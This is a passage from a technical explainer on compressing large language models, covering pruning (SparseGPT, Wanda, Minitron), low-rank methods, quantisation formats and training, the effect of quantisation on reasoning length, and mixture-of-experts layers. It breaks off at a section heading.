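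Once the rows have lost different weights, each row needs its own inverse Hessian, which would mean thousands of large matrix inversions for every weight matrix. SparseGPT avoids this by working through the columns from left to right and, after removing a weight, correcting only the weights to its right. At any column, the same positions can then be corrected in every row, so all the rows can share one inverse. The corrections are less thorough, but the computation falls by a factor of about the width of the layer. SparseGPT chooses which weights to remove in blocks of 128 columns, using the values already corrected for earlier removals.

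Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, in about four hours on one chip, using 128 text segments as calibration data. Removing half its weights left its perplexity almost unchanged (8.35 before, 8.21 after), while magnitude pruning raised it to about 43,000. Pruning harmed smaller models in the same family more.

Wanda simplifies the method further. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) score each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input (the square root of the sum of its squared values over the calibration data). They show that SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of this one if one ignores interactions between inputs. Wanda is therefore a version of Optimal Brain Damage applied to one neuron at a time, with the neuron's output in place of the training loss.

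Suppose we must remove one of a neuron's two weights. One is 0.5, with an input of norm 0.1, and the other is 0.1, with an input of norm 2. Magnitude pruning keeps the 0.5. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by its input's norm, which gives scores of 0.05 and 0.2, so it keeps the 0.1. This is the better choice, because removing the 0.1 would change the neuron's output by four times as much. Inputs this uneven occur in real language models. In models above about 6 billion parameters, a few entries of the activation vectors are around 100 times larger than typical ones, and setting them to zero seriously damages the model's predictions.

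Wanda also removes the same share of weights from every neuron, instead of ranking all the weights in a layer together. On LLaMA-7B with half the weights removed, this lowered perplexity from 7.95 to 7.26. Perplexity was 7.22 with SparseGPT, 17.29 with magnitude pruning and 5.68 for the original model. Computing the pruning scores took about half a second for Wanda and 203 seconds for SparseGPT. Adding SparseGPT-style corrections to Wanda gave no benefit at this level of pruning. When Sun and colleagues removed 70% of the weights, corrections lowered perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7, but both values are too high for the model to be of much use.

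Later methods refine these two. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients to Wanda's score. It computes them within a region of the network, which takes less computation than a pass through the whole model. *Thanos* (2025) starts from the Optimal Brain Surgeon criterion and prunes in blocks.

### Why scattered zeros often save no time

SparseGPT and Wanda normally produce unstructured sparsity, in which the zeros can fall anywhere. This gives little speedup on ordinary hardware, because a graphics chip reads a matrix in regular blocks and multiplies every entry, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. To skip the zeros, the software has to store the positions of the remaining weights and fetch the matching inputs one by one, which is often slower than doing the unnecessary arithmetic. Unstructured sparsity can still reduce storage. If half of a matrix's 16-bit weights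 are zero, storing the nonzero weights plus one bit per position to mark the zeros takes an average of 9 bits per weight.

A compromise is 2:4 sparsity, which requires two zeros in every four consecutive weights. This pattern is regular enough for circuits in recent Nvidia chips to skip the zeros. Sun and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 for the matrix multiplications in LLaMA-65B. But LLaMA-7B as a whole ran only 1.24 times faster (251 milliseconds instead of 312), because a model also does other work. The pattern also damages the model more, because a group of four important weights must lose two of them even if the next group contains nothing useful. Pruning LLaMA-7B to this pattern with Wanda raised its perplexity to 11.53.

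Structured pruning removes whole components and leaves smaller matrices without gaps, which any chip can process faster. Deleting a neuron removes a row from the first matrix of its feed-forward layer and a column from the second. Engineers can also delete attention heads or entries of the residual stream. Deleting an entry of the stream narrows every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. These are all width pruning, while depth pruning deletes whole layers. Each component contains both useful and useless weights, so structured pruning usually does much more damage than removing the same number of individual weights, and the model needs retraining.

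### Pruning followed by distillation

Nvidia's Minitron method combines structured pruning with distillation. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) uses it to make models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters from the 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4.

They first ranked the model's parts by running 1,024 text samples through it. This avoids computing gradients, which would take far more memory. An attention head or neuron ranks high if its output is large on average, and an entry of the residual stream ranks high if its values are large after normalisation. They tried two measures for layers. One was the rise in perplexity when a layer was removed. The other compared the direction of the vectors entering and leaving the layer, on the assumption that a layer that barely changes their direction does little.

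They then cut the lowest-ranked parts and trained the smaller model to match the original's output probabilities. Retraining the 8-billion-parameter model took 94 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the 3.8 trillion used to train Nvidia's earlier model of that size from scratch. They calculate that making the family of three models this way takes 1.8 times less computation than training each separately. This saving is much smaller than the fortyfold reduction in tokens because the largest model still needs full training.

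Muralidharan and colleagues found that a model's loss just after pruning was a poor guide to its quality after retraining. They compared several ways of shrinking the 15-billion-parameter model. Pruning only neurons and heads initially kept it closest to the original, with a KL divergence of 5.07, compared with 6.33 when they also narrowed the residual stream. After retraining on 1.8 billion tokens, the version with the narrower residual stream was closer, with a divergence of 0.37 compared with 0.42. They therefore recommend retraining several candidates briefly before choosing one.

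The retraining method also mattered. For the same amount of computation, a pruned 4-billion-parameter model retrained on ordinary text scored 24.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%. Retraining with distillation instead gave 37.8%, and pruning in two stages, via the 8-billion-parameter model, raised this to 42.5%.

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, applied the method to models whose training data they didn't have. They made two models with about 4.5 billion parameters from Llama 3.1 8B:

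| | Original | Width-pruned | Depth-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the residual stream's vectors | 4,096 | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Neurons per feed-forward layer | 14,336 | 9,216 | 14,336 |
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Speed relative to the original | 1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The depth-pruned model has as many parameters as the width-pruned model but runs faster, probably because layers have to run one after another. The width-pruned model is more accurate, especially at school mathematics. Sreenivas and colleagues made the depth-pruned model by removing 16 consecutive layers. Removing the 16 layers that seemed least important individually gave a lower loss, but that model did no better than chance on a test of commonsense reasoning.

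Llama's outputs were less useful for training the pruned models on data unfamiliar to Llama, so the researchers first trained the original model on about 100 billion tokens of the new text, a step they call teacher correction. Retraining each pruned model then took 94 billion tokens. They describe this as 150 times fewer than the 15 trillion used for Llama 3.1 8B, but that comparison leaves out the correction step, which roughly doubles the number of tokens for the first pruned model. An 8-billion-parameter model pruned from Mistral NeMo 12B needed 380 billion tokens of retraining.

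Other groups have adopted the recipe. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model for Polish, made by structured pruning and distillation on output probabilities alone.

### Lottery tickets and the value of inherited weights

A pruned model inherits both a structure and a set of trained weights, and researchers have disagreed about how much the weights matter. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork which would learn as well as the whole if trained alone from the same random starting values. To find such subnetworks, they trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and repeated these steps. In small image-recognition networks, subnetworks with less than 10 to 20% of the weights matched the full network, but they did worse when given new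 random starting values.

Later work narrowed the claim. Zhuang Liu and colleagues (2019) found that, with a well-chosen learning rate, the original starting values gave no advantage in their tests. Frankle's group found that in larger networks, the remaining weights had to be reset to their values from shortly after the start of training, not to their starting values. Chen and colleagues (2020) looked for such subnetworks in the language model BERT, starting from its pretrained weights, which are the result of long training rather than a random draw. Finding the subnetwork also saves no training, because it requires training the full network first, usually several times.

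Liu's group also reported that networks pruned in a structured way could do as well or better if trained from new random weights. In the Minitron experiments, a pruned model had a loss of 2.05 after 1.8 billion tokens, while a model of similar size with random starting weights had a loss of 3.95. That is very little training for a model of that size, whereas Liu's group trained their networks fully, so both results are consistent with inherited weights being mainly a head start. The head start is valuable because it avoids most of the computation needed for training.

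### Low-Rank Clone

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens*, argue that Minitron and similar methods waste information by discarding whole components. They cite an earlier method that removed half of Llama-7B and reduced its average score from 63.25 to 48.98. Their alternative, Low-Rank Clone, builds the student's weights from all of the teacher's.

Suppose a teacher layer has 8,000 neurons that each read a vector of 2,000 numbers from the residual stream, and the student's vectors should have only 1,000. Low-Rank Clone produces the student's matrix by multiplying the teacher's 8,000 × 2,000 matrix by a 2,000 × 1,000 projection matrix. Training adjusts the projections and a small number of normalisation parameters while the teacher's weights stay fixed, and afterwards engineers keep only the products. Deleting entries of the residual stream is a special case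 in which the projection consists of zeros and ones. A trained projection is more flexible because it can combine entries before discarding anything.

The student also learns to match the teacher's output probabilities and its activations inside each attention and feed-forward layer. It has as many layers and neurons as the teacher, and only the vectors passed between layers are shorter. Each student neuron therefore has a counterpart in the teacher, and training can compare the two directly. This correspondence might also help someone who has studied the teacher to inspect the student, though Hao and colleagues designed it for efficiency.

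A 1.7-billion-parameter student made from Qwen2.5-3B using 20 billion training tokens averaged 65.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for Qwen3-1.7B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens. The 20 billion figure excludes the tokens used to train the teacher. The benchmarks consist of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, so the scores are weak evidence about writing or long chains of reasoning.

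### Factorising a matrix

Low-rank factorisation replaces a layer's matrix with two thinner ones, keeping the size of the layer's inputs and outputs the same. This is usually done with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple components. Each component measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a number called the singular value, and produces an output along one direction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has up to 4,096 components. Truncated SVD keeps those with the largest singular values, and the number kept is the rank. No other matrix of the same rank has a smaller total squared difference from the original.

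Storing each component takes 4,096 numbers for each direction, or 8,192 in total. Rank 512 therefore gives the fourfold saving mentioned earlier, from 16.8 to 4.2 million numbers. At rank 2,048 the two factors hold 16.8 million numbers, as many as the original matrix, and at higher ranks they hold more. Even a 25% saving requires a rank of 1,536, which discards 2,560 of the 4,096 components, whereas pruning achieves the same reduction by removing a quarter of the weights. Factorisation therefore works well only if most components contribute very little.

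A component with a small singular value can still contribute a lot to the output, because its effect also depends on the inputs. Suppose one component has a singular value of 3 and a typical input strength of 0.1 along its input direction, while another has a singular value of 1 and an input strength of 5. They contribute 0.3 and 5 to the output, but plain SVD would discard the second because its singular value is smaller.

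As in SparseGPT and Wanda, the remedy is to minimise the error in the outputs *WX* instead of the error in the weights. Engineers compute a matrix *S* for which *SS*ᵀ equals *XX*ᵀ, the table of products between inputs. They then apply truncated SVD to *WS* and multiply the result by the inverse of *S*. This gives the matrix of the chosen rank with the smallest output error on the calibration data. A related method, SliceGPT, finds the directions in which activations vary most and removes the others from the model. Hao and colleagues object that such linear methods capture transformer weights poorly, and prefer to learn the projection by training.

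All the methods that use activations also depend on the calibration text. If the text is only in English, a direction that the model uses mainly for Polish will barely activate, and the factorisation may discard it.

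## Quantisation: storing numbers with fewer bits

Quantisation keeps all of a model's weights but stores each one less precisely, whereas pruning and factorisation reduce the number of weights. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Engineers usually take a group of weights, choose a set of allowed values across the group's range, and round each weight to the nearest one. The model file then stores which allowed value each weight was given, plus a scale factor for the group.

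### The rounding rule

The simplest 4-bit grid uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7:

scale = largest weight in the group (ignoring signs) / 7

stored number = weight / scale, rounded to the nearest whole number

restored weight = stored number × scale

For the weights 0.12, −0.48, 0.90 and 0.07, the scale is 0.90/7, or 0.129. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 0.93, −3.73, 7 and 0.54, which round to 1, −4, 7 and 1. Multiplying these integers by the scale gives restored weights of 0.129, −0.514, 0.90 and 0.129. The first three are within about 7% of their original values, but the last has nearly doubled.

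Rounding moves each weight by at most half the scale, so a smaller scale means less damage. The main difficulty is outliers, which are values much larger than the rest of their group. For example, changing 0.90 to 9.0 raises the scale to 1.29, so the other three weights all round to zero.

Many methods also store an offset, which lets the grid run from the smallest weight to the largest instead of extending equally far on both sides of zero. *Beyond 4 Bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the scale, which divides the range by 15 for a 4-bit grid. The original four weights run from −0.48 to 0.90, so the scale falls to 0.092 and the total squared error falls by more than half. An offset doesn't help much with an outlier, because the outlier still stretches the range.

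### Dealing with outliers

The simplest remedy is to give each small block of weights its own scale. If a row of 4,096 weights shares one scale, one outlier makes the grid coarser for the other 4,095. With blocks of 128, a common choice, it affects only the other 127 weights in its block. Storing a 16-bit scale for each block of 128 adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

Another approach treats the most important values separately. *TORQUE* (Ben Basat, Mitzenmacher and Vargaftik, 2026) describes an earlier method, LLM.int8(), that processes outlier features at 16 bits and everything else at 8. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) protects weights that are multiplied by large activations by rescaling them, so all the weights can stay at 4 bits.

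For example, a weight of 0.07 with an input of 10 should contribute 0.70 to the output, but after rounding to 0.129 it contributes 1.29. AWQ might multiply this weight by 4 and divide its input by 4, which leaves the exact product unchanged. The new weight, 0.28, is still below the block's maximum of 0.90, so the scale stays the same. It rounds to 0.257 and, with an input of 2.5, contributes 0.64. The largest possible rounding error in the output is now a quarter of what it was. Too large a multiplier would make this weight the largest in its block and widen the rounding steps for the other weights. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, explain that AWQ chooses the multipliers from calibration data.

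GPTQ, which Frantar, Alistarh and two colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the second-order criterion behind SparseGPT to rounding. It rounds a matrix's weights in sequence, adjusting the weights not yet rounded to compensate for each error. For example, if three weights of 0.4 have inputs that are always equal, rounding each to the nearest whole number reduces their sum from 1.2 to 0. GPTQ rounds the first to 0 and shares the missing 0.4 between the other two, making each 0.6. The second rounds up to 1, which is 0.4 too much, so GPTQ lowers the third from 0.6 to 0.2. The third then rounds to 0, giving a final sum of 1.

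As in Optimal Brain Surgeon, these corrections work best when inputs are strongly correlated. But Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman (2025) note in *OptRot* that a correction can push a weight past the end of the grid, and that researchers have constructed matrices on which plain rounding does far better than GPTQ. Such failures are rare in practice.

#### Rotating the coordinates

A rotation replaces a list of numbers with mixtures of them, without changing the sum of their squares. If *R* is a rotation, then *Wx* equals (*WR*ᵀ)(*Rx*), so a layer gives the same output when engineers rotate both its weights *W* and its inputs *x*. Rotation makes outliers much smaller because it spreads each one over many coordinates.

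In the example with an outlier, one suitable rotation adds the four numbers with different patterns of signs and halves each sum. It turns 0.12, −0.48, 9.0 and 0.07 into 4.36, 4.77, −4.72 and −4.17, which lowers the scale from 1.29 to 0.68. Rounding these numbers and rotating them back gives 0, −0.68, 8.85 and 0. This cuts the total squared error to a third of its value without rotation, although the two smallest weights still become zero. Spread over 4,096 coordinates, the same outlier would change each by only 0.14.

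QuaRot uses fixed rotations of this kind, called Hadamard rotations, while SpinQuant learns some of its rotations by training. Engineers can merge most of them into the stored weights, so that every matrix that writes to the residual stream produces rotated vectors and every matrix that reads from it undoes the rotation. The merged rotations add no running time. But the non-linear function inside a feed-forward layer acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its input would change the result. The software therefore has to rotate the neurons' outputs while the model runs.

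Sukthanker and colleagues used kurtosis to measure how well rotation removes outliers from weights. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. Rotation lowered it from 5.70 to 3.01 in Llama-3.1-8B. But the error from plain rounding to 2 bits in blocks of 128 fell only slightly, from 28% to 25% of the weights' squared size, probably because the small blocks had already limited much of the damage from outliers.

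OptRot, a more recent method, chooses the rotation that minimises the sum of the fourth powers of the rotated weights, which penalises large values heavily. For the four numbers above, rotation lowers this sum from 6,561 to 1,670. Gadhikar and colleagues report that OptRot quantises weights better than QuaRot and SpinQuant, and it needs no calibration data. However, it does worse when activations also have only 4 bits, because the best rotation for the weights isn't the best for the activations.

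TORQUE combines rotation with separate storage. Ben Basat and colleagues point out that when only a few numbers are very large, storing them precisely can be better than spreading them over all the others. It stores some of the largest values separately before rotating, then does the same with any large values that remain after rotation. In their experiments, each value stored this way takes 24 bits, including its position, so the method calculates how many to store separately for a given number of bits. They tested it on activations and the key-value cache, not on weights.

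### Weights, activations and the attention cache

Engineers can quantise weights once, before anyone uses the model. Activations change with every input, so the chip has to round them while the model runs. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, so the only speedup comes from reading the weights faster. W8A8 and W4A4 also use fewer bits for activations, so suitable chips can multiply faster too.

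Engineers can also quantise the key-value cache. For Llama-3-8B, storing the cache at 4 bits (written KV4) shrinks it from about 2.6 GB to 0.65 GB for a text of 20,000 tokens, not counting the scales.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested each kind of quantisation on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Most of their models were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They averaged accuracy over tests of mathematics, science and programming:

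| What has fewer bits | Loss of accuracy in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Weights, activations and cache at 8 bits | Less than 1 at every size |
| Weights at 4 bits | 1.4 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.8 at 32 billion |
| Weights at 3 bits | More than 10 at 1.5 billion, about 3 at 32 billion |
| Cache at 4 bits | 1.3 at 1.5 billion, less than 1 at 14 and 32 billion |
| Weights, activations and cache at 4 bits | More than 10 at 1.5 and 7 billion, 2.3 at 32 billion |

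These figures are for the best method in each setting, so an engineer who picks a method in advance may do worse. QuaRot worked well for the caches of the larger models but very badly for those of the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, where huge constants in the layers that produce the cache created outliers. Accuracy also fell more on harder tests. With everything at 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but none on primary-school arithmetic.

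For a fixed amount of memory, a large model with few bits per weight can be a better choice than a smaller model with more. Two 32-billion-parameter models with 3-bit weights each take up about 14.5 GB, roughly as much as a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. They scored around 17 points higher than the smaller model on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but ran more slowly.

### Four-bit floating-point formats

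Most weights are close to zero, so a grid with closer spacing there suits them better than an evenly spaced one. The 4-bit floating-point grid is spaced this way, with values of 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use this grid but differ in their scales. MXFP4 has one scale for every block of 32 values, and the scale must be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's format, has one for every block of 16 and allows values between powers of two. It also has a second scale for the whole matrix, which extends the range. Each block's scale takes 8 bits, so MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 uses 4.5.

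In the original example, NVFP4 could use a scale close to 0.90/6, or 0.15, and the four weights would become 0.15, −0.45, 0.90 and 0.075. MXFP4 would have to use 0.125 or 0.25. A scale of 0.125 reaches only 0.75, so it would reduce the 0.90 weight to 0.75. A scale of 0.25 reaches 1.5, so part of the grid would go unused and 0.90 would round to 1.0.

Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, cite research in which NVFP4 was more accurate than MXFP4 and 4-bit whole numbers on many models. The same research found that common remedies for outliers often fail to improve on plain NVFP4 because its blocks are so small. Liu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model lost 12.2 points when they used MXFP4 for weights and activations without further training, compared with 2.3 for the best method on an evenly spaced grid.

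### Training a model to tolerate rounding

The methods so far are forms of post-training quantisation, which rounds a finished model without retraining it. Quantisation-aware training continues training the model with the rounding in place. The model computes its predictions with rounded weights, while the software keeps a precise copy of each weight and updates that copy. Rounded values change in jumps, so rounding has no useful gradient, and the software usually calculates the updates as if the rounding weren't there. In the first example, the weight 0.07 rounds up to 0.129. If many small updates lower its precise copy below 0.064, it will round to zero instead.

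Full quantisation-aware training with a teacher takes far more memory than post-training quantisation. For Llama-3.1-8B, Sukthanker and colleagues estimate that it needs 112 GB, while 4-bit post-training quantisation needs 4 GB.

Quantisation-aware distillation uses the same rounding as quantisation-aware training, but it trains the quantised copy to match the original model's probabilities instead of to predict the next word of a text. In January 2026, Nvidia, which sells the chips that run NVFP4, published a comparison of the two methods by Xin and colleagues. They trained quantised copies of Llama Nemotron Super, a 49-billion-parameter model, on about 300 million tokens. After ordinary quantisation-aware training, the copy's loss on held-out text was 0.408, the same as the original's, but its KL divergence from the original was 0.311, so its probabilities were noticeably different. With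 distillation, the loss was slightly higher, at 0.416, but the divergence was only 0.004.

The difference also appeared in accuracy:

| Model and test | Original | Post-training quantisation | Quantisation-aware training | Quantisation-aware distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B, AIME 2025 | 46.0% | 32.3% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2, AIME 2025 | 71.1% | 69.8% | 67.1% | 71.5% |
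| AceReason Nemotron 7B, AIME 2025 | 63.5% | 58.7% | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| AceReason Nemotron 7B, LiveCodeBench | 54.3% | 52.0% | 45.9% | 53.3% |

AceReason had been through extensive reinforcement learning, and ordinary quantisation-aware training made it much worse than quantising it without further training. Reinforcement learning uses prompts without example solutions, because the model writes its own, so Xin and colleagues did the later training on the solutions AceReason had learned from before reinforcement learning. Ordinary training did badly because it trains the model to reproduce those solutions, which can undo what it learned afterwards. Distillation uses the solutions only for positions at which to compare the quantised model with its teacher, whose probabilities already reflect the reinforcement learning.

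The choice of text also mattered less than one might expect. Distilling AceReason on programming solutions alone brought its AIME score back to 62.0%, the same score as distilling on programming and mathematics together. The models needed between 300 million and 6 billion tokens, far fewer than in their original training.

Distillation wasn't always better; the two methods performed about equally on a model with only one stage of supervised training after pretraining. Xin and colleagues also chose which version of each model to report partly by its score on the test benchmarks, which probably inflated the results slightly. Some of the NVFP4 models are only partly 4-bit. In Nemotron 3 Nano, for example, the six attention layers and the layers just before them stay at 16 bits.

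Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Matching*, repeated the method on Nemotron 3 Nano and checked whether the student's activations still resembled the teacher's, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. In the last layer, the similarity was 0.983 after plain rounding but fell to 0.740 after distillation, even though distillation raised the AIME score from 85.0% to 87.9%. Adding a loss term that rewards similar activations restored the similarity to 0.985. On another model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the added term raised the AIME score from 68.5% to 72.3%.

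Some developers now publish 4-bit versions of their own models. Nvidia offers Nemotron 3 Nano, Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and two vision-language models in NVFP4. In 2025, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models with most of their weights in MXFP4, Google released 4-bit versions of Gemma 3, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking with 4-bit expert weights. Google and Moonshot used quantisation-aware training.

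### Below 4 bits

At 2 bits, each weight can take only four values. Sukthanker and colleagues found that the usual methods fail completely at this precision. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged 71.0% on seven question-answering tests at 16 bits. Its score fell close to the 29% expected from guessing when it was quantised to 2 bits with SpinQuant.

Vector quantisation works better at this level. It rounds several weights together by replacing a short list of weights with the nearest list in a codebook. Eight weights at 2 bits each take 16 bits, enough to choose among 65,536 lists. Rounding each weight separately allows as many combinations, but they form a regular grid, and many lie where few real lists of weights occur. A codebook's entries can go where they are most useful. On rotated weights from Llama-3.1-8B, the best possible separate rounding gave a squared error of 11.8% of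 the weights' squared size, and vector quantisation lowered it to 8.0%.

Phi-4-mini scored 61.8% at 2 bits with a codebook, and a short round of distillation that adjusted only the codebook raised this to 63.8%. Losses were larger for some models on tests that required longer answers, such as written-out solutions or code. On these tests, Phi-4-mini kept only 51% of its original score and Llama-3.1-8B kept 62%, while a larger Qwen3 model kept all of it.

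### Do quantised models write longer chains of thought?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. If a quantised model generates each token faster but writes more of them, part of the saving disappears. In April 2025, Liu and colleagues reported in their summary that quantised models did not write longer outputs. But two papers from June 2026, one by Lotfi and colleagues at Meta and one by Lian, Krichene and colleagues (*Quantization Inflates Reasoning*), concluded that low-bit models often do.

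Most of the disagreement disappears once the results are separated by bit-width:

| | Liu and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Distilled from R1, 1.5 to 70 billion parameters; QwQ-32B | Five of the same models, 1.5 to 32 billion | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B |
| Choice of each token | Random, at temperature 0.6 | Random, at temperature 0.6 | Always the most likely |
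| Change in length, 4-bit weights (AWQ) | Close to the original | −2% to +16% | +8% and +14% |
| Change in length, 3-bit weights (AWQ) | Longer, especially in small models | +5% to +149% | +276% and +33% |

Liu and colleagues found that outputs grew longer with 3-bit weights, and when weights and activations both had 4 bits. Their conclusion that length doesn't change applies to milder quantisation. At 4 bits, Lotfi and colleagues found length changes of 5% or less in four of their five models, and a 16% increase in the smallest.

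The larger increases that Lian and colleagues found may partly reflect their methods. They used only 100 questions from most tests, and they had the models always choose the most likely token, which can encourage repetition. They also averaged percentages across tests, so one extreme result can dominate the average. With 3-bit AWQ, Qwen3-4B wrote 45% more on AIME but 957% more on a set of simple programming problems.

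The quantisation method matters too. In Lotfi and colleagues' experiments with 3-bit weights, GPTQ lengthened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 49% and AWQ lengthened it by 276%. Calibration data can make a similar difference. Lian and colleagues found that 3-bit GPTQ averaged 28% accuracy and 30,000 tokens when calibrated on Wikipedia text, but 65% and 12,000 tokens when calibrated on the model's own mathematical reasoning. Lotfi and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on reasoning text and AWQ on general text, so their comparison probably favours GPTQ.

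#### Why the reasoning gets longer

Lotfi and colleagues compared the predictions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after 3-bit quantisation, at the same points in the same texts. The predictions differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at digits and mathematical symbols. The differences were also largest where the original model was least certain of the next word.

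Rounding errors change a word's probability more when the model is uncertain. Suppose they raise one word's logit by 0.5 relative to its only competitor. A probability of 98% would rise to 98.8%, while a probability of 50% would rise to 62%. Words that change the direction of the reasoning often appear at uncertain points, so small errors can lead the model to start another line of argument.

The extra reasoning can also keep the model from settling on a correct answer it has already reached. On 500 mathematics problems, the original model made 72 errors, 19 of them of this kind. With 3-bit AWQ, it made 265 errors, including 139 of this kind. In one case, the model correctly found that the largest eight-digit binary number is 255, then questioned what "eight-digit" meant and never finished.

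To test this explanation, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the logits of 50 words that express hesitation or a change of direction. The number of errors in which the model abandoned a correct answer fell from 139 to 58, and accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2%. Lowering the logits of random words had almost no effect on average. This supports the idea that hesitation causes some of the lost accuracy, but most of the loss remained, since the original model scored 85.6%. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty based on its test results. The penalty also shortened the original models' reasoning by 6% to 10%, because these models already hesitate and quantisation makes it worse.

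#### What remains of the saving

The net speedup is roughly the speedup per token divided by the growth in output length. Lian and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.2 to 1.4 times per token with 4-bit weights, so the benefit disappears once outputs grow by 20% to 40%. For Qwen3-4B, AWQ lengthens outputs by 8%, which leaves a net speedup of 1.11 to 1.29 times. Plain rounding lengthens them by 43%, which reduces overall speed to 0.84 to 0.98 times the original. In one timed run on a set of reasoning problems, Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits.

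The most extreme case in Lotfi and colleagues' results is the 1.5-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench. With 3-bit AWQ, its average output rose from 19,100 to 38,800 tokens, while its accuracy fell from 17.5% to 4.5%. The original model therefore generated about 109,000 tokens per solved problem, and the quantised one about 862,000, nearly eight times as many. Reducing weights from 16 bits to 3 makes reading them at most 5.3 times faster, so even with that speedup, each solved problem would take about 1.5 times as long.

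The weights still need less memory, but longer outputs enlarge the key-value cache and occupy the chip for longer. Lian and colleagues simulated this effect by varying the length of reasoning in Qwen3-30B on an H100 handling 64 requests at a time. Making the reasoning 10% longer reduced the number of requests completed per second by about 15%.

Telling the model to be brief did not reliably help. An instruction not to restate earlier steps shortened the 4-bit Qwen3-4B's reasoning on programming problems by 30%, but accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. Quantisation-aware training worked better. With 3-bit weights, the same model averaged 68% accuracy with 9,500 tokens, compared with 73% and 8,500 tokens at 16 bits.

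## Modules: mixtures of experts and parts that can be removed

A mixture of experts (MoE) uses only a small share of its weights for each token, whereas a quantised model still uses all of them. It replaces most or all of a transformer's feed-forward layers with many smaller feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few experts for each token. This reduces the computation needed to run a large model. The experts could also serve as modules that engineers use separately or remove, but ordinary training doesn't produce such modules, so researchers have developed training methods that do.

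### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

The layer processes one token's vector at a time. The router, usually a small matrix, turns the vector into one score for each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The layer then runs only the *k* experts with the highest probabilities. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write its output as

output = sum over the chosen experts of (probability × expert's output) + sum of the shared experts' outputs

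Suppose four experts get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With *k* = 2, only the first two experts run, and the layer adds 0.64 times the first one's output to 0.24 times the second one's. Many models first rescale the chosen probabilities so they add to 1, which makes them 0.73 and 0.27 here. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. These can learn what nearly all texts require, such as basic grammar, so the other experts don't each have to learn it.

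The router learns at the same time as the experts, and this can go wrong. An expert that the router chooses often gets more training and improves, so the router chooses it even more, while the neglected experts take up memory and contribute little. To prevent this, engineers add a load-balancing loss:

balancing loss = *n* × sum over all routed experts of (*f* × *P*)

*n* is the number of experts, *f* is the share of tokens the router sends to an expert, and *P* is the average probability it gives that expert. With four experts and *k* = 1, the loss is 1 when both tokens and probabilities are spread evenly, and 4 when the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1. Training can't adjust *f* directly because it is calculated by counting tokens, so it reduces the loss by lowering the router's probabilities for overused experts.

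### Less arithmetic, the same memory

EMO, a model trained by Wang and two co-authors, has 14 billion weights in total but uses only about 1 billion for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, and eight are active at a time. At two operations per weight, a token takes about 2 billion operations instead of 28 billion. But the chip's memory must hold all the experts, because the next token may need any of them. At 16 bits per weight, they take 28 GB, compared with 2 GB for an ordinary (dense) model that needs the same arithmetic.

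The extra weights improve the model. After 130 billion training tokens, an ordinary mixture of this size scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while a dense model with the same number of active weights scored 33.0%.

For a single user, the chip also reads fewer weights per token, but this advantage shrinks when it serves many users at once, because their tokens use different experts. If 32 tokens each used eight of EMO's 127 routed experts, picked at random, the chip would have to read about 88% of those experts.

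The largest models of this design need a lot of memory. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its 1,026 billion weights for each token. Even at 4 bits each, all the weights together take up more than 500 GB, so storing them requires at least seven H100 chips.

### Deleting experts

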